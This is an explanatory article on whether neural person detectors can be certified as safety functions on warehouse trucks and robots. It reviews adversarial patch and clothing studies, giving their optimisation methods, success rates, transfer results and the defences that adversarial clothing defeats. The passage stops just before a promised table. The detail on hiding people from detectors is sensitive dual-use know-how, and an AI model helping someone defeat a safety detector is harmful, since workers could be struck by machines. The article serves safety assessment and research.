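# What adversarial patches and distribution shift show about certifying neural person detectors

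## What a safety-rated person detector must do and how a neural one works

A person detector is a sensor system that detects whether someone is in a given area, usually so that a machine can slow down or stop before it hits them. For decades factories have relied on light curtains and laser scanners, which react to any object that is large enough. A newer kind uses a neural network trained on labelled images to find people in camera pictures. Such a learned detector can tell a worker from a pallet, which makes it attractive to builders of mobile robots, but it can also miss a person in plain view. Researchers have caused such misses with printed patterns, and have observed them with some workwear, in poor light and in unfamiliar surroundings. Their results bear on whether a machine builder may rely on a learned detector to protect people.

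When a worker steps out from between two racks into a warehouse aisle where a driverless truck is moving, the truck must sense the worker, establish that the worker is in its path, and brake within the distance that remains. ISO 3691-4, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard that covers such vehicles, uses the term "personnel detection means" for whatever senses people in the truck's path (ISO, 2023). One form is the "virtual bumper", a non-contact sensor with one or more detection zones, whose signal can stop the truck or change its speed or course.

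A robot cell poses the same problem in a smaller space. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres in which a humanoid robot moves small cubes between two workstations. A conveyor closes off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain guards the open side. When someone breaks the curtain, a fail-safe controller sends the robot a stop command by radio, and the robot may not move again until an operator acknowledges the event. The robot also carries a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and stops for obstacles by itself. Ding and colleagues left this second stop out of their safety argument because they had not established its reliability or its independence from the rest of the system.

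### Safety functions and performance levels

The light curtain in that cell performs a safety function, a machine function whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury. The lidar stop is an assistance function. It may well prevent accidents, but the designer does not count it when showing that the machine is safe enough. A learned detector can fill either role, but the standard of proof is far higher for a safety function.

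*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13849-1, 2023) has designers first remove hazards through the design itself, then add safeguards, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. Where a safeguard depends on a control system, they must determine how reliable that system has to be. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance, explains the usual method, which combines the severity of the possible injury, people's exposure to the hazard, and their chance of avoiding it. If the truck could kill, workers cross its route more than once every fifteen minutes, and they can normally step aside, the required performance level (PL) is d, on a scale from a to e. If they had practically no chance of getting away, it would be PL e.

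Each level corresponds to a range of PFH_D, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A parallel scale, the safety integrity level (SIL), comes from the wider field of functional safety. It has four levels, but ISO (2023) considers only the first three for machinery.

| Performance level | PFH_D, per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | at least 10⁻⁵, less than 10⁻⁴ | none |
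| b | at least 3 × 10⁻⁶, less than 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | at least 10⁻⁶, less than 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | at least 10⁻⁷, less than 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | at least 10⁻⁸, less than 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

PL d is the level that matters most here. TÜV Rheinland (2021), a German testing and certification company, lists it for personnel detection in a driverless truck's direction of travel, and builders of collaborative robots commonly aim for it too. Its upper limit is one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. In a fleet of 1,000 trucks that each run 4,000 hours a year, that limit would allow almost four dangerous failures a year, though each would injure someone only if a person were in the way.

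The figure applies to the whole chain from sensor to brake. Engineers add up the dangerous failure rates of its parts, so a safety function never achieves a higher level than its weakest component, according to the sensor maker Leuze's *Electro-sensitive protective devices*. Conventional electronics add little to the total. In a Siemens reference design that Ding and colleagues cite, the emergency-stop input and the controller together contribute about 6 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, less than one per cent of the PL d limit. A learned detector in such a chain could account for almost all of the permitted failures, and its failure rate would determine whether the chain met the limit.

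But a low PFH_D is not enough. Hauke and colleagues distinguish random failures, such as a worn-out relay, from systematic failures, which come from the specification, design, manufacture or use of the product and disappear only when someone changes one of these. They warn that good component reliability figures don't help if the designer has overlooked something fundamental or the customer installs the product in the wrong environment.

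### How conventional sensors detect

A light curtain sends a row of parallel infrared beams from one post to another, and the machine stops when an object blocks a beam. The spacing of the beams determines the smallest object the curtain can detect. In Omron's *Safety Light Curtain* catalogue, models for hands and arms detect objects 30 millimetres across, models for legs and bodies detect objects 55 millimetres across, and the product range meets PL e and SIL 3. The machine also stops if a transmitter dies or a cable breaks, because the receiver loses its light.

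A safety laser scanner locates objects in its detection zone by emitting pulses of near-infrared light and measuring how long each reflection takes to return. Under the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61496-3, updated in IEC (2025), the manufacturer must declare a smallest detectable object of between 30 and 200 millimetres and show with test pieces that the scanner detects it. In a simple scanner, the gap between neighbouring beams must not exceed half the diameter of the test piece, so that one complete beam always lands on it. A scanner may still miss a mirror-like surface, which can reflect the light elsewhere, or a very dark one, which can return too little. IEC therefore based the minimum reflectivity on people's clothing, and manufacturers publish the limit. Keyence's *Specs Safety Laser Scanner SZ-V series*, for example, gives a minimum reflectance of 1.8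 per cent and a maximum object speed of 1.6 metres per second.

Cameras can work on the same principle. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024) adopts unchanged an IEC specification for protective devices that calculate distance from two or more cameras. For whole-body detection, the test piece is a sphere of at most 200 millimetres, which represents the thickness of a body. The device must detect grey test pieces against a grey background, as well as black, white and retroreflective ones, and must not fail dangerously in direct sunlight or when the light fades to nothing. If dirt impairs detection, the device must switch the machine off within five seconds.

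It must also detect the test piece with a probability of at least 1 − 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ anywhere in the detection zone, which allows about three misses in ten million. Engineers can meet this requirement because the measured quantity is a position. They can determine how far the measurements scatter, assume a normal distribution, and enlarge the zone by five standard deviations.

None of these devices identifies what it detects. Both IEC documents exclude "complex classification or differentiation of the object detected", and a sack of flour of the right size stops the machine just as a person does. This causes many unnecessary stops. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) call zone-based methods highly conservative in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* because these methods treat every object in the zone as human. A truck that could recognise people might pass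 close to a stack of crates and slow down only if a worker were beside it.

### How a learned detector finds a person

Suppose the software scales each picture from the truck's camera to 640 by 640 pixels. The network passes these pixel values through many layers of arithmetic, whose millions of adjustable numbers came from training on labelled images. One common design divides the picture into three grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells, and computes a candidate box for each cell together with a confidence score between 0 and 1 for "person". Each picture therefore has 8,400 candidates, nearly all with scores close to zero. The scores rank the candidates but are not automatically probabilities, so a score of 0.9 need not mean that nine in ten such boxes contain a person.

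The software then discards every box that scores below a threshold. Suppose three overlapping boxes around a standing worker score 0.91, 0.84 and 0.62, a coat on a hook scores 0.41, and a second worker, crouching behind a crate, scores 0.38. A threshold of 0.5 would discard both the coat and the crouching worker. A threshold of 0.35 would keep both, so the truck would also stop for the coat.

The software still has to reduce the three boxes around the standing worker to one. The usual procedure, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Some newer networks learn to produce a single box per person and skip this step. Finally, the software checks whether a remaining box lies in the protected zone and, if so, sends the stop signal. Many designers require a detection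 in several consecutive pictures before the machine stops, which reduces false alarms but delays the stop.

If the crouching worker is alone in the aisle, the truck drives on, because the detector's output is the same as for an empty aisle. Yet the lens is clean, the processor has calculated correctly, and no component has broken, so a hardware self-test would pass. Among the conventional categories, this is closest to a systematic failure, because only a design change, such as further training, removes the cause. But engineers can usually trace a systematic failure in ordinary software to a faulty line or a gap in the specification, and there is no such line among a network's millions of learned numbers. Adding a second copy of the same network would not help, because it would miss the same worker, which is a common-cause failure. Whether PFH_D should cover recognition errors at all is disputed.

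### Measuring how well it does

To grade a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes drawn by hand. They measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 by 200 pixels, one shifted sideways by 20 pixels, share 16,000 pixels and cover 24,000, which gives an IoU of 0.67. Many benchmarks count a person as found when the IoU reaches 0.5.

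Recall is the share of the people present that the detector finds, and the miss rate is 1 − recall. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that contain a person. Lowering the threshold tends to raise recall and reduce precision, so each threshold gives one point on a curve of precision against recall. Average precision (AP) is the area under that curve, and a perfect detector scores 1. AP is the main figure on most benchmarks, but it can badly mislead a safety engineer.

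In a hypothetical test set with 1,000 people, a detector finds 950, scores each of them above any false alarm, and produces no box for the other 50. Precision stays at 1 until recall reaches 0.95, so the AP is an excellent 0.95. The miss rate is 5 per cent, and no threshold can lower it. If the builder sets a high threshold to avoid needless stops and loses another 50 people with middling scores, the miss rate doubles to 10 per cent. The AP remains 0.95 because it summarises all thresholds, not just the one the machine uses.

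A miss rate of 5 per cent is about 170,000 times what the stereo-camera specification allows for its test piece, though the comparison is rough because one figure concerns a sphere in a laboratory and the other concerns people in assorted photographs. A camera on a truck also takes several pictures of the same person. If misses in successive pictures were independent, the probability of missing someone five times in a row would be 0.05⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷, almost exactly the permitted value. They are not independent, because a worker whom the detector misses because of a crouching posture and a dark jacket will look much the same a tenth of a second later. How strongly misses are correlated between pictures matters more for safety than the average miss rate, and AP does not measure that correlation.

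### Distribution shift and adversarial examples

All these figures describe performance on a particular collection of images. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use, for example because of a new warehouse, a winter uniform or a dusty lens. A measured miss rate may not hold after such a shift. For a system that estimates a worker's posture and predicts the next movements, Thumm and colleagues bounded PFH_D at 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ with 99.999 per cent confidence, just inside the band for PL d. Their guarantee holds only if new data are statistically interchangeable with the calibration data, and they added a monitor to catch inputs that look unfamiliar. They also assumed that one person is present throughout, and left people entering and leaving the workspace to future work. They describe their bound as "necessary but not sufficient"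 for PL d.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model err. To attack a person detector, someone searches for a change that pushes the scores of all boxes around a person below the threshold. This is a routine calculation for an attacker with access to the network, because the method that adjusts the network's numbers during training can adjust the pixels of a pattern instead. The printed pattern is called an adversarial patch, and a person can carry or wear it. Even a large set of ordinary test images may contain nothing like the patch, so a detector can do very well on them and still fail whenever the patch is in view.

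Such failures raise the question of whether a learned person detector can serve as a certified safety function in a factory or warehouse, or should remain an assistance function beside a conventional sensor. The answer depends partly on experiments that measure how often detectors miss people, under what conditions, and whether defences or additional sensors prevent it. It also depends on legal and technical questions, including which conditions a manufacturer must anticipate. A computed pattern on a jacket may count as sabotage that no manufacturer has to anticipate, but a dark jacket in a dim aisle is part of normal operation.

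## Laboratory experiments with printed patches and clothing

Since 2019, researchers have printed adversarial patterns on cardboard, T-shirts and complete outfits and tested how often neural networks miss the person wearing or holding them. They usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test images in which the detector misses that person. In digital tests, software pastes the pattern into existing photographs or wraps it around a computer model of a person. In filmed tests, a real camera records someone wearing or holding the printed pattern. The filmed results matter more here because a camera on a warehouse truck would see only printed patterns, but most studies contain far fewer filmed results than digital ones.

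### How a pattern suppresses detections

The attacker starts with an arbitrary pattern, pastes it over the people in a large set of photographs and runs the detector. Software then adjusts the pattern's pixels to lower the detector's person scores, and the process repeats many times. Because one pattern has to work on many people, it also tends to work on people outside those photographs.

Such a pattern could still fail once printed, because ink, light and lenses all alter it. Before each time it pastes the pattern into an image, the software therefore randomly rotates and resizes it, makes it lighter or darker, and adds noise. The final pattern lowers the detector's scores under most of these changes.

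Hiding a person from a detector is harder than making a network mislabel an image. As Wu, Lim and colleagues explain in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes may overlap one person, and the detector will still find the person if even one box keeps a high score.

### From cardboard to T-shirts

The earliest of these patterns was a square of about 40 by 40 centimetres on cardboard. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, computed it for YOLOv2, a fast detector that locates and labels objects in a single pass, using pedestrian photographs from the public Inria dataset. In the digital test, YOLOv2 found 26 per cent of the people it had found without the patch. It found 87 per cent with a patch of random noise, so most of the loss came from the pattern rather than from covering part of the body. Thys and colleagues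 report that the printed patch worked "quite well" in the filmed test if the person held it in the right position, but they give no success rate. They also note that their patches transferred poorly to detectors of a very different design, such as Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each region.

Unlike cardboard, cloth bends and creases as its wearer walks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, recorded how a shirt with a checkerboard print deforms on a walking person and added these deformations to the random changes used in computing the pattern. They computed it from 40 short videos of one outdoor and three indoor scenes, then filmed 24 test videos with a phone. Each test video showed two or three people walking, one of them in the adversarial shirt. With a confidence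 threshold of 0.7, YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 57 per cent of the filmed frames. The rate was 64 per cent indoors, 47 per cent outdoors, and 59 per cent with people and places not in the training videos. When the pattern from the cardboard patch was printed on a shirt of the same style, the detector missed the wearer in only 18 per cent of frames.

The shirt worked well up to about 4 metres from the camera and within 20 degrees of a frontal view. At 30 degrees success dropped sharply because part of the pattern was out of sight, and beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer resolve the pattern clearly. At 1 to 2 metres, Xu and colleagues measured success rates of 63 per cent for a person running on the spot, 53 per cent for one crouching and 32 per cent for one sitting, whose body hid more of the shirt. When they tried a pattern on a detector it had not been computed for, success fell to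 between 10 and 13 per cent, even in digital tests. A pattern computed for both YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN succeeded 53 per cent of the time against YOLOv2 and 47 per cent against Faster R-CNN, also in digital tests.

Wu and colleagues worked on the same problem at about the same time, computing their patterns from 10,000 photographs in COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. They photographed a person in several adversarial shirts at ten locations, from the front and back and at two distances. The best shirts prevented YOLOv2 from detecting the wearer about half the time but did not work well against other detectors.

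Wu and colleagues' control experiments are more informative than this success rate. In digital tests, a plain grey rectangle lowered the average precision of one version of Faster R-CNN from 82 to 50 per cent by covering part of each person. A pattern computed for YOLOv2 lowered it to 22 per cent. Yet the same Faster R-CNN lost little accuracy when people held printed posters of the patterns in front of a camera. A successful poster also performed poorly when held upside down. The patterns therefore seem to exploit something specific in the trained network, and a busy print of similar colours would not have the same effect.

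To find out why patterns weaken outside the computer, Wu and colleagues printed photographs of people, dressed them in paper patterns and photographed these "paper dolls". Although the dolls involved no fabric, the attacks succeeded only slightly more often than with the large posters. They concluded that the camera causes most of the loss, through its limited pixels, image processing and compression. Movement also seems to weaken the attacks. In *3D Invisible Cloak*, a 2020 study of garments designed around the body's curves and wrinkles, success against YOLOv2 reached up to 100 per cent in static tests and 77 per cent in dynamic ones.

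### Garments that work from all sides

A pattern printed only on the chest does little when the wearer turns away from the camera. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, therefore computed AdvTexture, a repeating texture that lowers person scores in any large enough piece, so a tailor can cut it into any garment. They used the Inria photographs to make a separate texture for each of four detectors. They then filmed three people turning slowly on the spot 2 metres from a fixed camera, once in a laboratory and once on a brick path outdoors, which yielded 192 frames per garment.

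The adversarial clothing's success rate, averaged over nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, ranged from 70 per cent against YOLOv3 to 93 per cent against Faster R-CNN. A texture of random colours never exceeded 9 per cent. YOLOv2 almost always missed the wearer from the front and back but detected them more easily from the side, where less cloth faced the camera. A dress succeeded in 89 per cent of cases and a skirt in only 29 per cent. When the wearer of the T-shirt designed to fool YOLOv2 moved from 1.6 to 7 metres away from the camera, the success rate fell from 79 to 26 per cent.

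YOLOv3 predicts large, medium and small objects in three separate branches, and the texture probably acted mainly on the branch for medium-sized ones. At 2 metres the people looked too large for that branch, so Hu and colleagues halved the size of the frames before they ran the detector. That adjustment would not be available with a truck's camera. As the truck approaches, a worker appears larger and passes from one branch to the next, so a pattern that suppresses only one branch would work for only part of the approach.

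Adversarial clothes transferred inconsistently between detectors. Those computed for YOLOv2 never succeeded against Faster R-CNN, but those computed for Faster R-CNN succeeded 62 per cent of the time against YOLOv2, 24 per cent against YOLOv3 and 90 per cent against RetinaNet. Wu and colleagues had found the opposite in digital tests, where patterns for YOLO detectors transferred to Faster R-CNN better than the other way round. An attacker could not have predicted from either study which pattern would work on an unfamiliar detector.

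AdvTexture is garish, and a supervisor would notice it. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) restricted the pattern to patches of a few colours that resemble military camouflage. They computed this pattern, AdvCaT, on a three-dimensional model of a clothed person, with simulated stretching and folding. Ninety-three volunteers rated how natural the shirts looked on a scale from 1 to 7, and AdvCaT scored 4.9, compared with 5.1 and 6.1 for two ordinary patterns.

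Three actors, aged 25 to 27 and between 175 and 178 centimetres tall, wore the printed shirts and trousers. Faster R-CNN missed them in 86 per cent of the filmed images. It missed nobody when they wore random camouflage, and missed them in 19 per cent of images when they wore a version of the printed pattern computed without simulated folding. The attack's success rate stayed above 61 per cent within 4 metres of the camera.

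Hu and colleagues also found that a common way of measuring attack success can greatly exaggerate it. Earlier studies often treated a person as missed unless the detector's box reached an IoU of 0.5 with the correct box. If the correct box measures 100 by 200 pixels and the detector draws a box of 200 by 250 pixels around it, the IoU is 0.4, and the attack counts as a success even though the detector has found the person. In a digital test against Faster R-CNN, AdvTexture's success rate was 99.98 per cent with a required IoU of 0.5, but 22 per cent with 0.1 and 1.4 per cent with 0.01. AdvCaT's success rate stayed above 95 per cent throughout.

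If a truck stops whenever a person's bounding box touches its protected zone, an oversized box works as well as an exact one and may even stop the truck earlier. AdvTexture reported a 93 per cent success rate against Faster R-CNN on film, but it counted a person as detected only if the predicted box overlapped the true one with an IoU of at least 0.5. An oversized box could fail that test and still stop the truck, so the figure probably overstates how often a truck would have driven on.

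### Whole walks and unfamiliar detectors

All of these figures are averages over separate frames, whereas a truck's camera films a continuous approach. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) optimised a clothing pattern to keep YOLOv3's scores low from the first frame of a walk to the last. They simulated a person walking at about 1 metre per second in a patterned shirt, trousers and hat, including the movement of the cloth. The simulated camera was 4 metres away and looked down at 40 to 70 degrees, as a surveillance camera might.

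For the filmed test they mounted a camera 2.5 to 3 metres above the ground and recorded 48 clips of about three seconds each, half of them indoors. They filmed from twelve directions, and the walker started 3 metres away. They do not give the number of wearers. A frame counted as missed if the score was below 0.3 or the IoU below 0.1, a stricter test of the attack than most earlier studies used. On average, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 86.2 per cent of a clip's frames, but the wearer stayed hidden throughout in only 19 of the 48 clips (39.6 per cent).

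The share of frames missed and the share of clips missed entirely both matter for safety. Each clip has about 180 frames. If misses were independent from frame to frame, a detector that misses 86.2 per cent of frames would miss all 180 in about two of every trillion clips. The detector missed every frame in 19 of 48 clips, so multiplying miss rates across successive frames would underestimate the chance of missing a person throughout a clip by many orders of magnitude.

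The share of frames missed is also a poor guide to how often a person goes undetected for a whole clip. When Zhou and colleagues optimised the pattern on single frames instead of whole walks, the detector still missed 71 per cent of the filmed frames, but only 2 of 48 clips passed without a detection. Without the patterned hat, it missed 62 per cent of frames and 6 whole clips. A worker in a plain safety helmet would be closer to the case without the patterned hat.

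How a machine would have behaved depends on its stopping rule. A truck that stops at the first detection would have stopped in at most 29 of the 48 clips with the full outfit, though perhaps too late. If it needed detections in several consecutive frames, it would probably have stopped in fewer.

The same outfit also worked against networks that Zhou and colleagues had not used to design it. In the filmed clips it succeeded in 84 per cent of frames against YOLOv8, 81 per cent against YOLOX, 70 per cent against an older detector called SSD, and 63 per cent against Deformable DETR, which has a quite different architecture. These rates are much higher than the 10 to 13 per cent of the 2019 T-shirts, and they weaken the argument that a manufacturer can protect a detector by keeping its network secret.

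In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) present TriPatch, a method for making a patch, rather than an outfit, that transfers between detectors. The patch lowers the person scores, shifts the boxes and interferes with non-maximum suppression, so that one stage of the detector cannot make up for an error in another. They tested it digitally on eight detectors, from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN. For every pairing of a detector used to compute the patch and a detector under attack, average precision fell below 45 per cent of its value without the patch. The paper's text and results table are inconsistent about which detector in a pairing was the target, so it is unclear which direction of transfer works best.

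Volunteers also wore a printed version, 24 centimetres square, at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and at angles of up to 30 degrees, with 20 trials for each combination. Yan and colleagues report the strongest effect at 1 to 1.5 metres. A truck that first detected someone at that distance would have very little room to stop.

The most recent of these garments appears in *AdvTiles*, in which Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) assembled camouflage from small square tiles and optimised both the tiles and their arrangement. They placed a computer model of a person in 912 street scenes from a driving dataset, rendered each scene in sun, rain, dusk and darkness, and kept 1,216 of the resulting 3,648 images for testing. Their main result, an average success rate of 86.2 per cent across several detectors, appears to come from digital tests. It matches the figure from Zhou and colleagues' filmed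 walks only by coincidence.

Against YOLOv5 alone, AdvTiles had a success rate of 97.5 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for random camouflage. AdvTexture reached 96.9 per cent in the same test when Wang and colleagues repeated its pattern over the whole outfit, so the area covered seems to matter at least as much as the tile design. A pattern computed for YOLOv8 also succeeded against YOLO26, released in 2026, in 63 per cent of images.

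The success rate of AdvTiles clothing fell with distance, from 95.9 per cent at 3 metres to 93.0 at 6 metres and 60.8 at 9 metres. The detector also missed more people in random camouflage, which has no computed pattern, with the rate rising from 16.8 per cent at 3 metres to 32.2 at 9 metres. AdvTiles therefore added 79 percentage points to the miss rate at 3 metres and 29 at 9 metres. On film, AdvTiles clothing succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time from most directions, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues do not report in the main paper how many people or frames this test included.

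### From the laboratory to the warehouse

Several studies measured the same attack both digitally and on film.

| Study | Detector | Digital success | Filmed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | YOLOv2 | 74% | 57% |
| Xu and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 61% | 47% |
| *3D Invisible Cloak* | YOLOv2 | 87% | 77%, dynamic tests |
| Hu and colleagues, AdvCaT | Faster R-CNN | 99% | 86% |
| Zhou and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 95% | 86% |

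Printing and filming the patterns lowered their success rates by between 8 and 17 percentage points, which is less than one might expect. In each case, however, the pattern's designers also chose the camera position, the distance and the detector. Success can fall much further when someone else chooses them. AdvCaT succeeded in 95 per cent of its designers' digital tests against YOLOv3. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, with the camera high above the walker, it succeeded in 41 per cent against the same detector. Wang and colleagues measured 74 per cent against YOLOv5. A success rate measured with one combination of pattern, detector and camera set-up is therefore weak evidence about other combinations.

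Most of the attackers also had complete access to the network, because they chose detectors that anyone can download. Someone who wanted to deceive the detector on a commercial truck would usually have to compute the pattern on a different network and hope that it transferred. Transfer has become more likely since 2019, but results still range from zero to more than 90 per cent. Different training data offer only partial protection. When Wu and colleagues tested patterns computed with one collection of photographs against detectors trained on another, average precision still fell by a large margin. A network trained on a manufacturer's own warehouse images would differ further from these research models. The detectors in these experiments also had no special defences and used ordinary colour pictures, without thermal or distance sensors.

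The AdvTexture tests used only three people, and the AdvCaT tests used three of nearly the same height and age. The 192 frames of a garment are not independent trials, because they show the same three people turning around. The percentages are therefore uncertain, but a few people are enough to disprove the claim that a detector always finds a person in plain view. Estimating a rate of dangerous failures per hour would require more people, as well as knowing how often such clothing appears in a warehouse and whether workers would wear it deliberately.

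Low image resolution is another limitation, though its effect is hard to predict. Zhou and colleagues filmed at 1,920 pixels across and then reduced the frames to the size each detector accepts. For YOLOv3 that was 416 pixels, a loss of nearly four-fifths of the horizontal detail. Sharper images would show more of the wearer's face and hands, but they would also preserve the pattern at greater distances. Their attack succeeded least often against Deformable DETR, which received the largest images, and second least often against SSD, which received the smallest, so resolution alone does not explain the differences between detectors.

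Distance probably matters most for a moving machine. Suppose a truck travels at 2 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It covers 1 metre before the brakes act and 2 metres while braking, so it must detect a worker from at least 3 metres away. If the worker is in an open aisle, the camera takes many pictures between 10 and 3 metres, and most printed clothing loses its effect over much of that range, so the truck would probably stop. If the worker steps out from between two racks 3 metres ahead, the camera takes its first picture of the worker at the distance where the clothing works best.

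Commercial products also do more with their detections than research models do. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which reports the first large-scale measurements of physical attacks on commercial traffic-sign recognition in cars, found that these systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attacker must therefore prevent detection at every moment that could trigger the memory. An attack with a high success rate per frame can thus have a much lower success rate against the complete system.

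A truck could have a similar memory, remaining stopped after one detection until an operator acknowledged the event, like the robot in Ding and colleagues' cell. Anything less than a full stop would be harder to justify because workers, unlike signs, move, so an old detection soon gives the wrong position. Memory also requires a first detection, so it would not have helped in the 19 clips in which YOLOv3 never detected Zhou and colleagues' walker.

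## Experiments on defences against patches and clothing

The detectors in those experiments had no defence against patches, so the results don't show whether a defended detector would have found the wearer. Many defences now exist, but most of their designers tested them against small patches, and often against patterns computed without regard to the defence. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account, usually by computing the pattern against the detector and the defence together. A defence that stops only non-adaptive attacks may still be useful in a warehouse where nobody knows how the detector works, but it cannot support a claim that printed patterns no longer hide people.

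### How the defences work

The largest family of defences searches each picture for suspicious regions and masks them before the detector runs. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) dampens areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Jedi finds areas whose pixel values are unusually varied and fills them in. Segment and Complete (SAC) and NAPGuard each use a second neural network trained to recognise patches. *DisPatch* (2025) describes a more drastic version that uses a generative model to redraw the picture, replacing the patch with ordinary content.

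Another defence, Feature Norm Clipping (FNC), works inside the detector. For each part of a picture, the network computes a list of numbers called features. Adversarial patches tend to make these numbers unusually large, so FNC caps their size. Adversarial training changes the network itself by including attacked images, correctly labelled, in the training data. The usual version alters every pixel of these images by an amount too small to notice. The Universal Defensive Frame (UDF) surrounds the picture with a computed border that counteracts patches.

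Some of these methods work fairly well against small patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven defences using 94 types of patch and eleven detectors. Without a defence, the patches reduced the AP for people to 31 per cent on average, and the best three defences raised it to about 76 per cent. When Zheng and colleagues adapted the attacks to the defences, SAC failed easily, but a masking method called PAD remained effective. They attribute this to PAD's large and complex model, which makes it hard to calculate how to change a pattern to defeat it. This protection is weak because someone may find a better way to do the calculation. PAD also needs about 30 seconds per image, and a truck moving at 2 metres per second would travel 60 metres in that time.

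Masking can also hide people from the detector. In a filmed test with 30 printed patches, Zheng and colleagues found that PAD tended to mask people as if they were patches. SAC has a similar problem with harmless clothing. When simulated people wore a random texture, adding SAC to Faster R-CNN reduced its AP from 89 to 48 per cent, so a worker in a boldly patterned shirt might be safer without SAC.

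### One set of clothes against nine defences

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report the figures for random texture in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*. They suspected that defences would fail against larger patterns, and first tested this with FNC, which does not depend on patch size. The usual patch has sides one-fifth as long as the diagonal of the person's bounding box. For a person who fills a box of 60 by 175 centimetres, that is 37 centimetres, about the size of the cardboard patch from 2019.

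At this size, FNC kept the AP of Faster R-CNN above 53 per cent even against adaptive patches, compared with 37 per cent for the undefended detector. The advantage shrank as the adaptive patch grew, and at 1.5 times the usual side length (56 centimetres in the example) the defended detector did no better than the undefended one. Patches of that size computed without regard to FNC left the defended detector's AP above 60 per cent, so defeating FNC required both the larger area and knowledge of the defence. Zhang and colleagues varied the size only for FNC, so other defences may fail at other sizes.

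A shirt and trousers cover more of the body than a board that large, which few people would carry through a warehouse. Zhang and colleagues therefore computed a clothing pattern against three versions of Faster R-CNN at once: one undefended, one with adversarial training and one with FNC. They printed it on a shirt and trousers and filmed two actors, 178 and 188 centimetres tall, turning around 4 metres from the camera. An attack succeeded if no "person" box with a confidence above 0.5 overlapped the correct box with an IoU above 0.5. They also filmed clothes with a pattern computed against the undefended detector alone.

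| Defence | Method | Success of clothes computed for the undefended detector | Success of clothes computed for three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | training on attacked images | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD | masking | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| UDF | protective frame | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| LGS | masking | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Jedi | masking | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| APE | limiting features | 92.2% | 94.5% |
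| SAC | masking | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | masking | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| FNC | limiting features | 95.3% | 98.4% |

The single set of clothes designed for three versions defeated every defence in at least 64.8 per cent of the images. When the wearer faced the camera, it defeated each one more than 80 per cent of the time. Seven of the nine defences were not used to compute the pattern, so an attacker would not need to know which defence a product uses.

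With SAC or NAPGuard, the success rates were the same as with no defence, for these clothes and for every other set in the test, so their masks apparently made no difference. Yet NAPGuard was among the best three defences in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, who left clothing to future work. A network trained to find a square patch on a person probably does not recognise a garment as a patch.

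Adversarial training gave by far the best protection against clothes designed for the undefended detector, cutting their success rate from 96.1 to 5.5 per cent. This is the strongest evidence in favour of a defence, because someone who bought such clothes would often know nothing about the detector. But a designer who anticipates adversarial training can overcome it, since clothes designed specifically against it succeeded in 76.6 per cent of images.

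Requiring an IoU of 0.5 may exaggerate all these rates, as it did for AdvTexture. The filmed test involved only two people and one type of detector, so it does not give the miss rate of a defended truck.

### Defences designed with clothing in mind

Two newer defences do considerably better. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) modifies adversarial training to cover both patches and clothing. For about half the objects in the training images, the software places a square at a random position near the object's centre. It divides the square into 64 smaller squares and selects the 32 where changes would affect the detector's errors most. It changes the pixels in those 32 squares by up to a quarter of the brightness range, and every pixel in the image by up to 1.6 per cent. The detector then trains on the altered images.

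Training on ordinary square patches alone gave an AP of only 1.6 per cent against AdvTexture, the repeating pattern that works from all sides. Adding faint changes to the whole image raised AP to 24.9 per cent, and choosing the most sensitive squares raised it to about 60 per cent. Simply enlarging the training patches made the results worse, possibly because the larger patches destroyed too much information about each object.

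*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) combines ordinary adversarial training with a new kind of masking. The software compares neighbouring pixels, then shrinks the picture by half and repeats the comparison to find contrasts at several scales. It blurs any region where the contrast exceeds a threshold. The detector then examines the original picture and three blurred versions, and the software merges the results.

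The following digital tests used adaptive attacks, so each pattern was specific to the defence.

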